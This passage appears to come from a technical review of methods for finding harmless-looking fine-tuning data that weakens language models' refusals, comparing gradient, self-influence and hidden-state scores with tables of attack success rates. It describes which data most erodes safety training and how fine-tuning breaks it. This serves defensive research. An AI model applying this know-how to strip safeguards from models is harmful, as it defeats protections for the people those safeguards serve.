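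Reddy and colleagues think insecure code is linked less directly to general malice than harmless instruction data is to lost refusals, so the first link depends more on the particular model and its state. This is plausible. Their filter for Tulu 3 used scores from an original model with only 0.6 billion parameters, yet it reduced successful attacks on models from other families.

A larger scoring model does not reliably give a better signal either. Across original Qwen2.5-Coder models, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. In a separate test, Reddy and colleagues used gradients to predict which mathematics problems a model would learn to solve. They found that shrinking the scoring model reduced accuracy too much, and they advise choosing its size by experiment.

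### Pooling signals from several models

If each model's ranking is partly peculiar to that model, averaging several rankings should cancel some of the peculiarities. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose this in *DataShield: Uncovering Risky Fine-Tuning Data Across LLMs*. Zhang and colleagues had published a different method under the same name a month earlier. Wu and Qi's method pools hidden states, so it tests averaging across models but not gradient similarity.

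The method uses Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B as scoring models. In each, Wu and colleagues first look for the layers that most affect refusal. They strengthen and weaken one layer at a time by 10% or 20% and count how many of 110 requests the model then refuses. The requests are harmless but sound risky, such as one about how to "kill time". They keep the three layers that change this number most.

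Next, they take 100 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful response and a safe one, and record the hidden states at the chosen layers. LARF would average the states for each kind of response into a single vector. For each kind of response, Wu and colleagues instead keep the 16 perpendicular directions that capture most of the states' squared length. This preserves some of the differences between kinds of harm that an average would lose.

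A candidate example with hidden state h is then compared with each set by the formula

φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²,

where the columns of U are the 16 directions. The result is the share of h's squared length that lies along those directions, from 0 to 1. If h were (3, 4) and U contained only the first axis, for instance, φ would be 9/25, or 0.36. The risk score is the harmful share minus the safe share, averaged over the K scoring models:

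r(z) = (1/K) Σₖ [φ(hₖ(z), U_harm,k) − φ(hₖ(z), U_safe,k)].

Hidden states, like gradients, cannot be compared directly between models, so the method scores each example separately with each model's hidden states and then averages the scores. A variant scores stretches of text within a response and excludes the riskiest ones from the training loss. It marks these stretches by character position because different models split the same text into different tokens.

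### How far do the models agree?

To measure agreement between models, Wu and colleagues scored Alpaca and Dolly separately with the three models and with Gemma-2-9B. They then selected the riskiest 20% of each dataset according to each model's scores. For every pair of models, they computed the Jaccard overlap, the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.51 on Alpaca and 0.42 on Dolly.

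They describe this overlap as low, but it is well above chance. Two selections of equal size share about 68% of their examples at an overlap of 0.51, and about 59% at 0.42. Two random selections of 20% would share only a fifth of their examples, for an overlap of 0.11. The riskiest fifth was therefore mostly the same across models from four different developers.

The models' rankings agreed much less. The average Spearman correlation, which compares the order of examples and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly. Wu and colleagues report the correlation separately for each cutoff, so they probably computed it only among the selected examples. That would explain how it could be so low despite an overlap of 0.51. Across the whole dataset, that overlap would by itself imply a correlation of nearly 0.3, unless the models disagreed systematically elsewhere. If so, the models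 broadly agree on which examples are risky but not on which are the riskiest. A selection of the 100 highest-ranked examples should therefore transfer less well between models than a filter that removes the top fifth of the data.

The kinds of task selected also differed between models. On Dolly, the examples selected using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 included many open questions and brainstorming tasks, while those selected using Mistral included more tasks of extracting information from a passage, and those selected using Gemma 2 included more summaries. These measurements come from hidden states, and gradient rankings may agree more or less closely across models.

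### Is the model's own score better than a borrowed one?

Wu and colleagues also compared gradient scores from another model with gradient scores from the model they were about to train. With each set of scores, they removed the 20% of Dolly with the highest bidirectional scores and trained on the rest. The table gives the ASR in percent on HEx-PHI and HarmBench, in that order. GPT-4o rated the responses, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as a successful attack.

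| Model trained | Random removal | Gradient score from another model | Gradient score from the model itself | Pooled hidden-state score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 61.8 / 73.1 | 38.6 / 47.1 | 21.5 / 27.8 | 19.1 / 25.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.2 / 34.8 | 25.2 / 32.7 | 19.2 / 28.5 | 7.6 / 16.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.3 / 49.8 | 29.1 / 36.8 | 18.5 / 28.1 | 10.2 / 18.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.7 / 29.3 | 12.2 / 18.8 | 19.8 / 29.1 | 5.5 / 11.6 |

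Averaged over all eight results, the ASR was 42.6% after random removal, 30.1% with a gradient score borrowed from another model and 24.1% with the model's own score. Borrowed scores gave about two-thirds of the improvement over random removal that the model's own scores gave, but results varied widely. On Qwen3-4B, the borrowed score was hardly better than random removal. On Gemma-3-12B, it worked well, while the model's own score brought almost no improvement. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's own score will work better than a borrowed one.

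The choice of scoring model mattered too, though less. When Wu and colleagues tried four other filtering and masking methods with either Qwen2.5 or Mistral as the only scoring model, Mistral gave an ASR about two to four points higher in every comparison. Qwen2.5's advantage was no greater when the model being trained was Qwen3 than when it was Phi-3 or a Gemma model. Using a scoring model from the same family apparently brought no extra benefit here, although scores transferred strongly within the Llama 2 family.

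The pooled score gave the lowest ASR in every row, although none of its three scoring models was the one being trained. It's less clear how much pooling contributed, because the method also replaces averages with sets of directions. The experiment meant to isolate that change may also have varied the number of scoring models, since its results for the version with averages are identical to those for LARF with a single scoring model. When Wu and colleagues varied only the number of scoring models, the ASR generally fell as they added more, but adding a fourth lowered it only from 13.4% to 13.1% on HEx-PHI.

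Gradient scores could be pooled in the same way, because each model's bidirectional score is also a single number per example. The obstacle is computing time, since every scoring model would need a backward pass for every example. Wu and colleagues timed both methods on about 14,000 Dolly examples. The gradient method took 503 minutes with Gemma-2-27B as the scoring model, while the pooled hidden-state method took 64 minutes with its three smaller models.

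## Do other signals predict safety loss better?

A gradient score needs a backward pass through the model for every candidate example. Few developers would have reason to run these passes if a signal that needed less compute ranked the data equally well. Several groups have replaced gradients with the model's internal activations, and one has kept the gradient but dropped the comparison with harmful examples.

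### Hidden states in place of gradients

He and colleagues proposed an alternative alongside their gradient score. They run each instruction and response through the aligned model and keep h(z), the final hidden state at the last token of the response. For each harmful anchor z′, they select the candidates with the highest cosine similarity,

sim(z, z′) = ⟨h(z), h(z′)⟩ / (‖h(z)‖ ‖h(z′)‖).

This method takes one forward pass per example and no backward pass. It uses only harmful examples as anchors and keeps them separate, so a candidate can qualify by closely matching just one of them, which the averaged gradient score doesn't allow.

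The gradient of a single weight matrix shows what hidden states leave out. For each token t, let xₜ be the activations entering the matrix and δₜ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The matrix's gradient is the sum over tokens of the products δₜxₜᵀ, so the dot product of two examples' gradients is

⟨G, G′⟩ = Σₜ Σₛ (xₜ · x′ₛ)(δₜ · δ′ₛ).

Hidden-state similarity resembles the factor xₜ · x′ₛ, which depends on the text so far. The other factor, δ · δ′, depends on how the model's predictions would have to change. Suppose a dangerous request appears once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. Just before the response begins, the activations are identical, and their dot product might be 5. But the two targets require different changes to the predictions, so δ · δ′ might be −0.4, and this pair of positions would contribute 5 × (−0.4) = −2 to the gradient similarity.

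He and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why hidden states worked well on Alpaca, less well on Dolly and badly on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the top subset did less damage than the bottom one, with an ASR of 18.3% against 47.3%. They conclude that hidden states are a noisier signal because they don't correspond to parameter updates.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because only the gradient score had safe anchors. Without them, the gradient score reversed the order on Dolly in much the same way, so their absence may explain the failure on GSM8K. The choice of token may also have contributed, since every GSM8K solution ends in a number, whatever the problem is about.

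### Self-influence, a score without harmful examples

Guan and colleagues treat the search as outlier detection. They reason that safe examples are familiar to an aligned model and harmful ones are outliers, so harmless outliers might also push the parameters somewhere unsafe. To find them, they use self-influence, the dot product of an example's gradient with itself:

Self-Inf(z) = ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z; θ)⟩ = ‖∇ℓ(z; θ)‖².

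For the color question with the invented gradient (2, −1), this is 2² + 1² = 5. Pruthi and colleagues had used the same quantity to find mislabeled training data, because a wrong label tends to produce a large gradient that few other examples share.

Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 examples with the highest self-influence made it much more harmful than training on random examples did. But nearly all of those 100 examples had very short answers. Typical answers in the examples selected from Dolly are "Moon River", "cities" and "Michael Caine", and a few look like stray words left by the dataset's writers.

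To test whether short answers alone caused the safety loss, Guan and colleagues drew 100 random examples from each of several length groups and trained a separate model on each set. They tested the models on HEx-PHI's first category, illegal activity. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens raised the harmfulness score sharply, but it also made the model useless for most purposes. A model trained on one-token answers responded to a request for an addictive medicine with a single word. Models trained on the highest self-influence examples had usefulness scores of 1.58 on Dolly and 1.60 on Alpaca, compared with 5.40 for the original model.

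The corrected score adds a term for length,

S(z) = log(Self-Inf(z) + 1) + log(len(a) + 1),

where len(a) is the number of tokens in the answer. Take a two-token answer with a self-influence of 100,000 and a 100-token answer with 10,000. The raw score ranks the short answer first. Under the corrected score, the long answer wins, because 10,001 × 101 is about 1,010,000 and 100,001 × 3 is about 300,000.

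Guan and colleagues say they take logarithms because self-influence, which ranges from about 100 to 1,000,000, would otherwise dominate a sum or a product. This is true of a sum, but adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying, so the correction is in effect a product. A better argument for the correction is that longer responses tend to have smaller gradients. If token gradients were independent, the squared norm of a response's gradient would be inversely proportional to the number of tokens, and multiplying by that number would cancel the effect of length. Real token gradients are not independent, so the correction is only approximate.

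With the correction, self-influence did about as well as the bidirectional score at finding damaging examples for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Top 100 examples chosen by | Harmfulness, Alpaca | Harmfulness, Dolly | Usefulness, Alpaca | Usefulness, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected self-influence | 3.47 ± 0.26 | 3.71 ± 0.10 | 3.85 ± 0.16 | 3.48 ± 0.27 |
| Bidirectional score | 3.52 ± 0.08 | 3.40 ± 0.26 | 4.06 ± 0.25 | 4.01 ± 0.33 |

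The difference in harmfulness is about two standard errors on Dolly and negligible on Alpaca. On Qwen2-7B the two scores were again similar, at 3.22 for self-influence and 3.05 for the bidirectional score.

### Size or direction?

These results complicate the case for gradient similarity. The bidirectional score uses only a gradient's direction, while self-influence uses only its size. If both find equally damaging data, finding that data does not require measuring similarity to harmful examples, and gradient size may account for part of the effect that He and colleagues attributed to direction.

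The two scores may be linked because both select answers the aligned model would rarely give. A response that opens with a bare "1." may produce a large gradient because the model was more likely to open with a sentence, and the same gradient may point away from refusal because refusals are sentences too. Alternatively, the two scores may select different examples that do similar damage for different reasons. Measuring the overlap between the two sets of 100 would help distinguish these explanations.

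A weakness of gradient size as a safety signal is that it doesn't show which way an example moves the model. An unexpected refusal of a harmless question could produce as large a gradient as an unexpected numbered list, although the two would move the model in opposite directions. Guan and colleagues removed refusals by keyword before scoring, so their experiments largely avoid this case. The experiments also concern the highest-ranked examples, and provide no evidence that an example with a small gradient is safe.

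Wang and colleagues make the general objection that the size of a parameter change, without its direction, cannot isolate the loss of safety from other effects of training. To get the directions for their own score, they train one copy of the model on harmful responses and another on people's preferences for safe ones, and record how far each copy's parameters moved. For each weight matrix m, they then compare a candidate's one-step update ΔWₘ with the two movements:

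SQSD(z) = Σₘ ⟨ΔWₘ(z)/‖ΔWₘ(z)‖, V̂_danger,m − V̂_safety,m⟩,

where each V̂ has length one. Without the scaling, a first-order expansion gives each comparison a simple meaning. The dot product of the update with the movement towards the harmful copy approximates the learning rate times the amount by which the example's loss is lower in that copy. An example scores high if a model trained to be harmful would find its response more natural than a model trained to be safe.

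Without the scaling, short responses tended to get higher scores, and the ranking was much worse at separating risky from less risky data. This suggests that uncorrected gradient size mostly measures how short a response is. It is consistent with the self-influence results, since Guan and colleagues also had to correct for length.

### LARF: hidden states from a chosen layer

He and colleagues used the hidden state from the final layer. Li and colleagues argue that refusal depends especially on particular layers, and their method, LARF, first finds the most sensitive layer.

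The search resembles the one in Wu and colleagues' pooled method, which counts refusals of harmless but risky-sounding requests. Li and colleagues multiply the weights of one layer by 1 + α and then by 1 − α, and define the layer's sensitivity as

k_l = max over α of (refusals at 1 + α − refusals at 1 − α)/α,

with α set to 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose the model refuses 70 requests when a layer is 10% stronger and 40 when it is 10% weaker, which gives 30/0.1 = 300. If the counts at 20% are 84 and 36, the result is 48/0.2 = 240, and the layer's sensitivity is 300. With α above 0.2, many layers began to behave erratically. The search starts at layer 11, because earlier work had found little sign of safety behavior before that. It chose layer 13 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5.

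LARF next takes the chosen layer's output at the end of each response. It averages these vectors over harmful responses to get r_unsafe, and over refusals of the same requests to get r_safe. A candidate with vector r receives the score

score(z) = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe).

This score has the same form as the bidirectional gradient score but uses activations instead of gradients. To check the layer search, Li and colleagues ranked Alpaca separately with each layer from 11 to 31 and trained Llama 3 on the top 1,000 examples from each ranking. Layer 13 gave the highest ASR on all three tests.

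The examples that LARF ranks highest are mostly long lists. In Alpaca as a whole, about 276 of every 1,000 responses are point-by-point lists, and the average response is 138 tokens long. Among LARF's top 1,000, between 516 and 872 are point-by-point lists, depending on the model, and average lengths range from 333 to 354 tokens. These figures include the base rate missing from He and colleagues' counts of lists. A simple rule such as "choose long lists" might find much of the same data without a model.

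### DataShield: a direction from refusal to compliance

DataShield (Zhang et al., June 2026) measures how far a training response lies from what the model would have done anyway. It pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmful response and a refusal. At each layer, it averages the activations over the tokens of each response, then subtracts the mean for refusals from the mean for harmful responses. The result, v, is a direction from refusal to compliance.

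They choose the layer without altering any weights. For each layer, they compute the share of the variance along v that lies between the two kinds of response rather than within them. If the variance between the groups is 8 and within them is 2, the share is 0.8. The share was highest at layer 14 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and at layer 19 in Qwen2.5. LARF uses the output of layers 13, 13 and 18, which are states 14, 14 and 19 in Li and colleagues' numbering. If both teams count states the same way, two unrelated tests led to the same state in all three models.

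With v scaled to length one, the score of a candidate is

CSS(z) = (h(training response) − h(model's own response)) · v.

If the training response projects to 3.0 along v and the model's own response projects to 2.2, the score is 0.8. Because of this subtraction, a response the model would have produced on its own scores near zero, just as it would give a small gradient. Plain hidden-state matching lacks this property.

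Generating a response to every prompt would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues instead use the activation at the last token of the prompt. Across seven datasets with both compliant and refusing responses, the average of this substitute correlated above 0.9 with GPT-4's ratings of compliance. But almost any measure that separates compliance from refusal would pass this test, and a developer needs a measure that distinguishes among compliant, harmless responses.

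### GradSafe and SEAL

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) aims to detect jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get around a model's refusals. It pairs a prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure", computes the gradient on a small set of safety-critical parameters, and compares it with the gradients of known unsafe prompts. Applied to training data, it would use this reply in place of the actual response.

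*SEAL* (2024) describes a ranker trained by two nested optimizations. One fits the model to the weighted fine-tuning data, and the other adjusts the data weights so that the fitted model also does well on a separate safe dataset. The ranker needs a lot of safe data, and Li and colleagues suspect that their set of over 100,000 examples included some that weaken refusal.

### Accuracy and running costs

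Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model on the top and bottom 1,000 examples of Alpaca and of Dolly, and tested it on DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI. As another baseline, they ranked the data by how likely each example was to be unsafe according to Llama Guard 3, a text classifier. The ASR columns below show the average of their 18 results for each method. The last two columns show running time multiplied by the number of GPUs. The timings come from Li and colleagues for Alpaca on A100s, and from Zhang and colleagues for 10,000 Alpaca examples on the slower L40.

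| Method | ASR, top 1,000 (%) | ASR, bottom 1,000 (%) | GPU-hours, Li | GPU-hours, Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataShield | 61.5 | 2.3 | – | 0.5 |
| LARF | 53.6 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Bidirectional gradient score | 48.7 | 20.7 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.7 | 29.2 | – | – |
| GradSafe | 36.5 | 33.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| *SEAL* | – | – | 48 | 80 |

The accuracy figures for *SEAL* are omitted because they can't be right as published. Of its 18 results for the top subsets, 16 are identical to the results for the bottom subsets, and 16 are identical to figures in Li and colleagues' earlier paper. The random baseline also looks doubtful, because each model has the same HEx-PHI result for Alpaca and Dolly. Comparing the top and bottom subsets avoids relying on that baseline.

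At the top of the ranking, LARF beats the gradient score by an average of five points, which is small compared with the differences between the two teams' runs. On Llama 3.1 with Alpaca, the top gradient subset had an ASR on DirectHarm4 of 11.0% in Li and colleagues' experiment and 28.5% in Zhang and colleagues'. The second figure is slightly above the random baseline, so the gradient score's failure on that model may be less severe than it first appeared.

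The hidden-state methods have a much clearer advantage at the bottom of the rankings. Training on the examples they ranked lowest left an average ASR of 2% to 4%, compared with 21% for the gradient score. Most of the gradient score's higher average came from Dolly, where low scores also predicted safety poorly in He and colleagues' experiments. For someone assembling a safe training set, this difference matters more than a few points of ASR at the top of the rankings. However, each team found its own method to be the best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

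Llama Guard's result is surprising because moderation models flagged none of the harmless examples that Guan and colleagues selected. Its probabilities apparently contain useful information even below the flagging threshold. It may also have found some openly dubious content. One of the Dolly examples Zhang and colleagues print as high-risk explains how to fake a fever to stay home from school. Ranking such examples highly is useful, but it is much easier than detecting danger in a list of party games.

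In both sets of timings, the gradient score took more than 20 times as many GPU-hours as LARF, even though Li and colleagues counted only the time spent computing gradients. Zhang and colleagues criticize LARF for its laborious layer search, but in their timings LARF was three times faster than DataShield. Those timings cover sorting the data and may leave out the search, which a developer would run only once per model.

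### Too few tokens or too many?

Zhang and colleagues object to gradient scores that compute the loss on only the first ten tokens, because they think the signals that matter often come later. As evidence, they point to the bidirectional score's weak results on Llama 3.1. But comparing that score with DataShield doesn't isolate the effect of truncation, because the two differ in many other ways. The same researchers also found that training on high-risk data changed the model's predictions on harmful requests most at the first few tokens of the response, which supports using only the opening tokens.

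Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that taking the gradient over a whole long response dilutes the harmful signal. The gradient sums contributions from every token, and most tokens in a long harmful answer are ordinary words. Li and colleagues conclude that gradient methods face a dilemma, since a short prefix can miss later content and a long response weakens the similarity.

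Pan and colleagues hid openly unsafe examples among 41,573 harmless conversations, using 97 from one source in one experiment and about 65 from another source in a second. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each mixture and tried to recover the unsafe examples from gradients. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one and about 0.2% for a random order. In the experiment with about 65 unsafe examples, the gradients of words such as "and" and "the" scored between 4% and 7%, while those of words such as "poison" and "weapon" scored between 13% and 27%.

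The words clearly differ in how much they help, but the same experiment gives a reason to doubt that blurring makes the gradients useless. Gradients of the model's complete harmful responses scored 35.4%, more than any of the single words listed. Pan and colleagues raised this to 74.1% by replacing the model's own responses as anchors with a few unsafe training examples that a classifier had flagged and people had checked. With the other unsafe set, the same change raised the score from 4.7% to 52.0%. The new anchors came from the same source as the examples the researchers were looking for, which could explain much of the improvement without any reduction in noise.

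The argument also applies only partly to harmless data. Weighting the words that name a weapon helps to find hidden instructions for making it. A list of activities for children contains no such words, and its effect on refusal probably depends more on how the response begins. With harmless data, He and colleagues' use of only the first ten tokens already reduces blurring, because it leaves out the subject matter that follows.

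Reddy and colleagues use the full response, but they compare Tulu 3 with tens of thousands of unsafe responses, so the accidental wording of any one should have little effect. To make this practical, they compress each layer's activations and output gradients separately, which reduces the layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 grid of numbers. They then approximate the grid by the product of two vectors, and store 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity at each layer is the product of two dot products, one for each kind of vector, so it keeps the information about corrections that hidden-state methods drop.

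Most of the saving comes from running the backward pass through only the last four transformer blocks. Processing all of Tulu 3 this way took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, or about 0.03 GPU-seconds per example. The bidirectional score took about 1.3 GPU-seconds per example in Zhang and colleagues' timings, but on slower hardware and with a model more than ten times as large. Full-length gradients can therefore be fast enough to compute for large datasets, at least with a small scoring model.

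Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks using the same mathematics test they used to compare scoring models of different sizes. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684 and two gave 0.65, while six or eight added little. The best layers may be different for refusal, since LARF and DataShield both found their strongest safety signal near the middle of Llama 3's 32 layers, far below the last four.

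## Does a high score explain the loss, or would any harmless data do?

Ranking training data is useful only if some harmless examples weaken refusal much more than others. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason so far to doubt that they do. Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, and the model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests. After training on 100 random examples, it answered 76.2%. They conclude that refusal is so fragile that ordinary fine-tuning can break it without any specially damaging examples.

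### Low-scoring examples that still broke refusal

Guo and colleagues tested three versions of the model. One was the version Meta released, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.2% on HEx-PHI. They gave the other two extra safety training, one on 256 examples (Align-256) and the other on about 10,000 (Align-10k), which brought the ASR to zero. They then trained all the parameters on harmless data with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes as He and colleagues. GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

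One ranking of Alpaca compares each example's gradient with a reference gradient from Pure-Bad. The other uses the length-corrected self-influence score of Guan and colleagues. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Random 100 | Least similar to harmful gradients | Lowest corrected self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.20 | 52.70 | 66.67 |
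| Align-256 | 83.00 | 54.20 | 61.82 |
| Align-10k | 63.40 | 54.55 | 70.61 |

Under the first ranking, the low-scoring examples did less damage than random ones to every version, by 24, 29 and 9 points. The gaps were smaller under the second ranking, and on Align-10k the low-scoring examples did seven points more damage than random ones. Guo and colleagues write that both rankings show the same overall trend, which leaves out this reversal. They used two random seeds and report no spread. Elsewhere they give 59.6% instead of 63.4% for what appears to be the same random-data experiment, so the reversal could be chance, though the gaps of 24 and 29 points are less likely to be.

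They also state that the highest-ranked examples do comparable damage, but give no figure for them in the main results or the appendix. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the better-supported half of He and colleagues' claim, that high-scoring examples are unusually damaging.

The evidence supports Guo and colleagues' conclusion that gradient direction changes how severe the loss is but isn't necessary for it. The result isn't confined to one dataset or model. After training on 100 Dolly examples, the three versions of Llama 3.1 reached between 64.5% and 71.0%, and the corresponding versions of Qwen2.5-7B reached between 67.8% and 79.6%. But gradient similarity can still predict harm if high-scoring examples cause more of it than the rest, even if they aren't the only cause, and He and colleagues had themselves found that random data weakens refusal.

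### Fisher information and the last layer

The alternative explanation is that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions in the parameters, mostly in the last layers, and that any fine-tuning is likely to disturb them. Guo and colleagues measure this sensitivity with Fisher information. For N requests xᵢ with responses yᵢ, let sᵢ be the gradient of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ), which is the loss gradient with its sign reversed. The estimated Fisher matrix is

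F = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ.

A small parameter change Δθ shifts the model's output probabilities by a KL divergence of about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix and KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to a change in that direction. If two directions have eigenvalues of 100 and 1, a step of length 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 along the first and 0.005 along the second.

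Guo and colleagues computed F separately for each weight matrix, once from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and once from 100 science questions paired with correct answers. In the original model, the largest eigenvalue was 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science, so refusal depends on fewer directions. Extra safety training shrank the largest refusal eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the largest eigenvalue 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the output of the layer's feed-forward network back into the model's running state.

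The sharpening may result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. The estimate uses fixed refusals as targets, and a model that has stopped refusing assigns them lower probability, which makes their gradients larger. At the output, the gradient with respect to the target token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If p falls from 80% to 33%, the square of that gradient grows by a factor of (0.67/0.2)², or about 11. Comparing refusals with science questions doesn't rule this out, because the model still answered most of the science questions correctly.

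Guo and colleagues also tested the last layer by activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another during a response. They defined the refusal margin as the highest score among refusal tokens minus the highest among compliance tokens, at the first position of the response. Copying the last layer's state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference in margin. For example, if the aligned model had a margin of 8 and the fine-tuned model −2, the patched margin would be about 7.7.

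This figure is weak evidence of where the damage arose, because it would be close to 100% regardless of the source. Only a normalization and the matrix that turns the state into token scores come after the last layer, so replacing the state there replaces nearly everything that determines the first token. The smaller effects of patches at earlier layers are more informative, but we should expect some increase with depth because each patch changes only one position in the text.

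Better evidence supports the claim that fine-tuning leaves the model's knowledge of harmful requests intact. When Guo and colleagues measured the scores at each layer, the refusal signal still rose across the fine-tuned model's layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. Training on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. They don't report whether the repaired models also began to refuse harmless requests, and such broader refusal would also lower the ASR.

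Starting the fine-tuned Align-10k model's responses with a refusal such as "I'm sorry" cut its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. This is weaker evidence, because Qi, Panda and colleagues got a similar drop with a base model that had no safety training.

### Would a better ranking have done more?

If refusal is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, the direction of an update matters a great deal. The Fisher account is therefore a poor argument against gradient scores in general, though a better one against measuring direction only by similarity to harmful examples.

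The bidirectional score may already measure part of what the Fisher account requires. Guo and colleagues build F from the gradients of refusals, and He and colleagues use the average gradient of a set of refusals as the safe anchor. When refusal gradients mostly share one direction, the main eigenvector of F lies close to their average. In that case, the subtracted term measures movement along roughly the direction to which refusal is most sensitive.

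As Guo and colleagues describe it, their first ranking leaves this term out. Rankings by harmful anchors alone had already proved unreliable on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The second ranking doesn't measure similarity to harm, and Guan and colleagues never tested whether examples at its low end are safe.

So neither ranking tests the bidirectional score. In Li and colleagues' experiment on the same model, the examples this score ranked lowest did much less damage than random ones. But that experiment used LoRA, and its data may have included refusals, so it is unclear how the score would do under Guo and colleagues' settings.

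### How harsh was the training?

Those settings damaged general ability as well as refusal. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the released Llama 3.1 fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 25 updates on random Alpaca examples. After training on 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Few developers would deploy such a model. Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that fine-tuning with badly chosen settings can unintentionally break safety.

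General damage to a model's abilities can't fully explain the loss of safety, though. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, while the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. In Guan and colleagues' tests, random Alpaca examples made Llama-2-7B-Chat much less useful but no more harmful.

The training method made a much larger difference. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and with ASAM, which trains every parameter but favors values where small changes affect the loss less. The table gives the ASR in percent on HEx-PHI after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

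| Model | All parameters | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, released | 75.4 | 63.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1, Align-256 | 85.7 | 77.6 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1, Align-10k | 59.6 | 42.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5, released | 63.6 | 32.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5, Align-256 | 72.4 | 18.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5, Align-10k | 67.5 | 24.5 | 2.5 |

With LoRA, both released models refused slightly more than before fine-tuning. The claim that any 100 harmless examples reduce safety therefore holds for these models with full fine-tuning at this learning rate, but not with LoRA, which many people use because it needs less memory. LoRA only partly protected the Llama versions with extra safety training, and it protected them less as the amount of data grew. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, the three Llama versions had attack success rates of 31% to 59%.

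If sharpness in the last layers caused the safety loss, as the Fisher account holds, then ASAM, which avoids sharp regions, should prevent much of it. It did on Qwen2.5, where the ASR fell by 31 to 54 points. On Llama 3.1, the ASR fell by only 8 to 18 points, so either sharpness explains the loss less well there or ASAM did little to reduce the sharpness.

### Why a high random baseline leaves little to predict

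With the same settings, He and colleagues had measured an ASR of only 13.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on random Alpaca examples. Guo and colleagues measured 76.2% on Llama 3.1. The tests and judges differ, but probably not by enough to explain a 63-point gap. Most of the gap presumably comes from differences between the models.

The attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on random data limits how well any score can appear to work. If that baseline is 13.0%, the ASR for the highest-scoring data can be up to 87 points higher, but if it is 76.2%, the difference can be at most 24 points, even with a perfect ranking. Once the model has answered a request harmfully, the ASR also doesn't measure any further increase in its tendency to comply.

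Odds allow a fairer comparison. Llama 3.1 gives 3.2 harmful responses for every harmless one after fine-tuning on random data (an ASR of 76.2%), and 1.1 after fine-tuning on the low-ranked examples (52.7%). Choosing low-ranked examples therefore cut the odds to about 35% of their value for random data. The same cut would lower Llama 2's ASR from 13.0% to 4.9%, close to the 3.8% that He and colleagues measured for their lowest-ranked subset. Their highest-scoring examples multiplied Llama 2's odds by about 13. On Llama 3.1, that would raise the ASR from 76.2% to 97.7%, a gain of 21.5 points, compared with 53.5 on Llama 2. These conversions assume that selection changes the odds by the same factor on both models, which nobody has tested. But they show that the 52.7% result is compatible with a ranking about as informative as the one on Llama 2.

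A developer, however, cares less about the odds than about the result. A model that answers half of all harmful requests is unsafe, even if different data would have made it answer more of them.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly compare high-scoring and random examples on two newer models. They took the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained each model in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' responses to AdvBench from 1 to 5.

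| Model and training | Before | Random Alpaca | Random GSM8K | High-scoring Alpaca | Pure-Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, all parameters | 1.11 | 1.76 | 1.38 | 3.70 | 4.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 4.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all parameters | 1.24 | 2.92 | 3.42 | 3.68 | 3.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | 1.24 | 2.68 | 3.63 | 3.15 | 4.55 |

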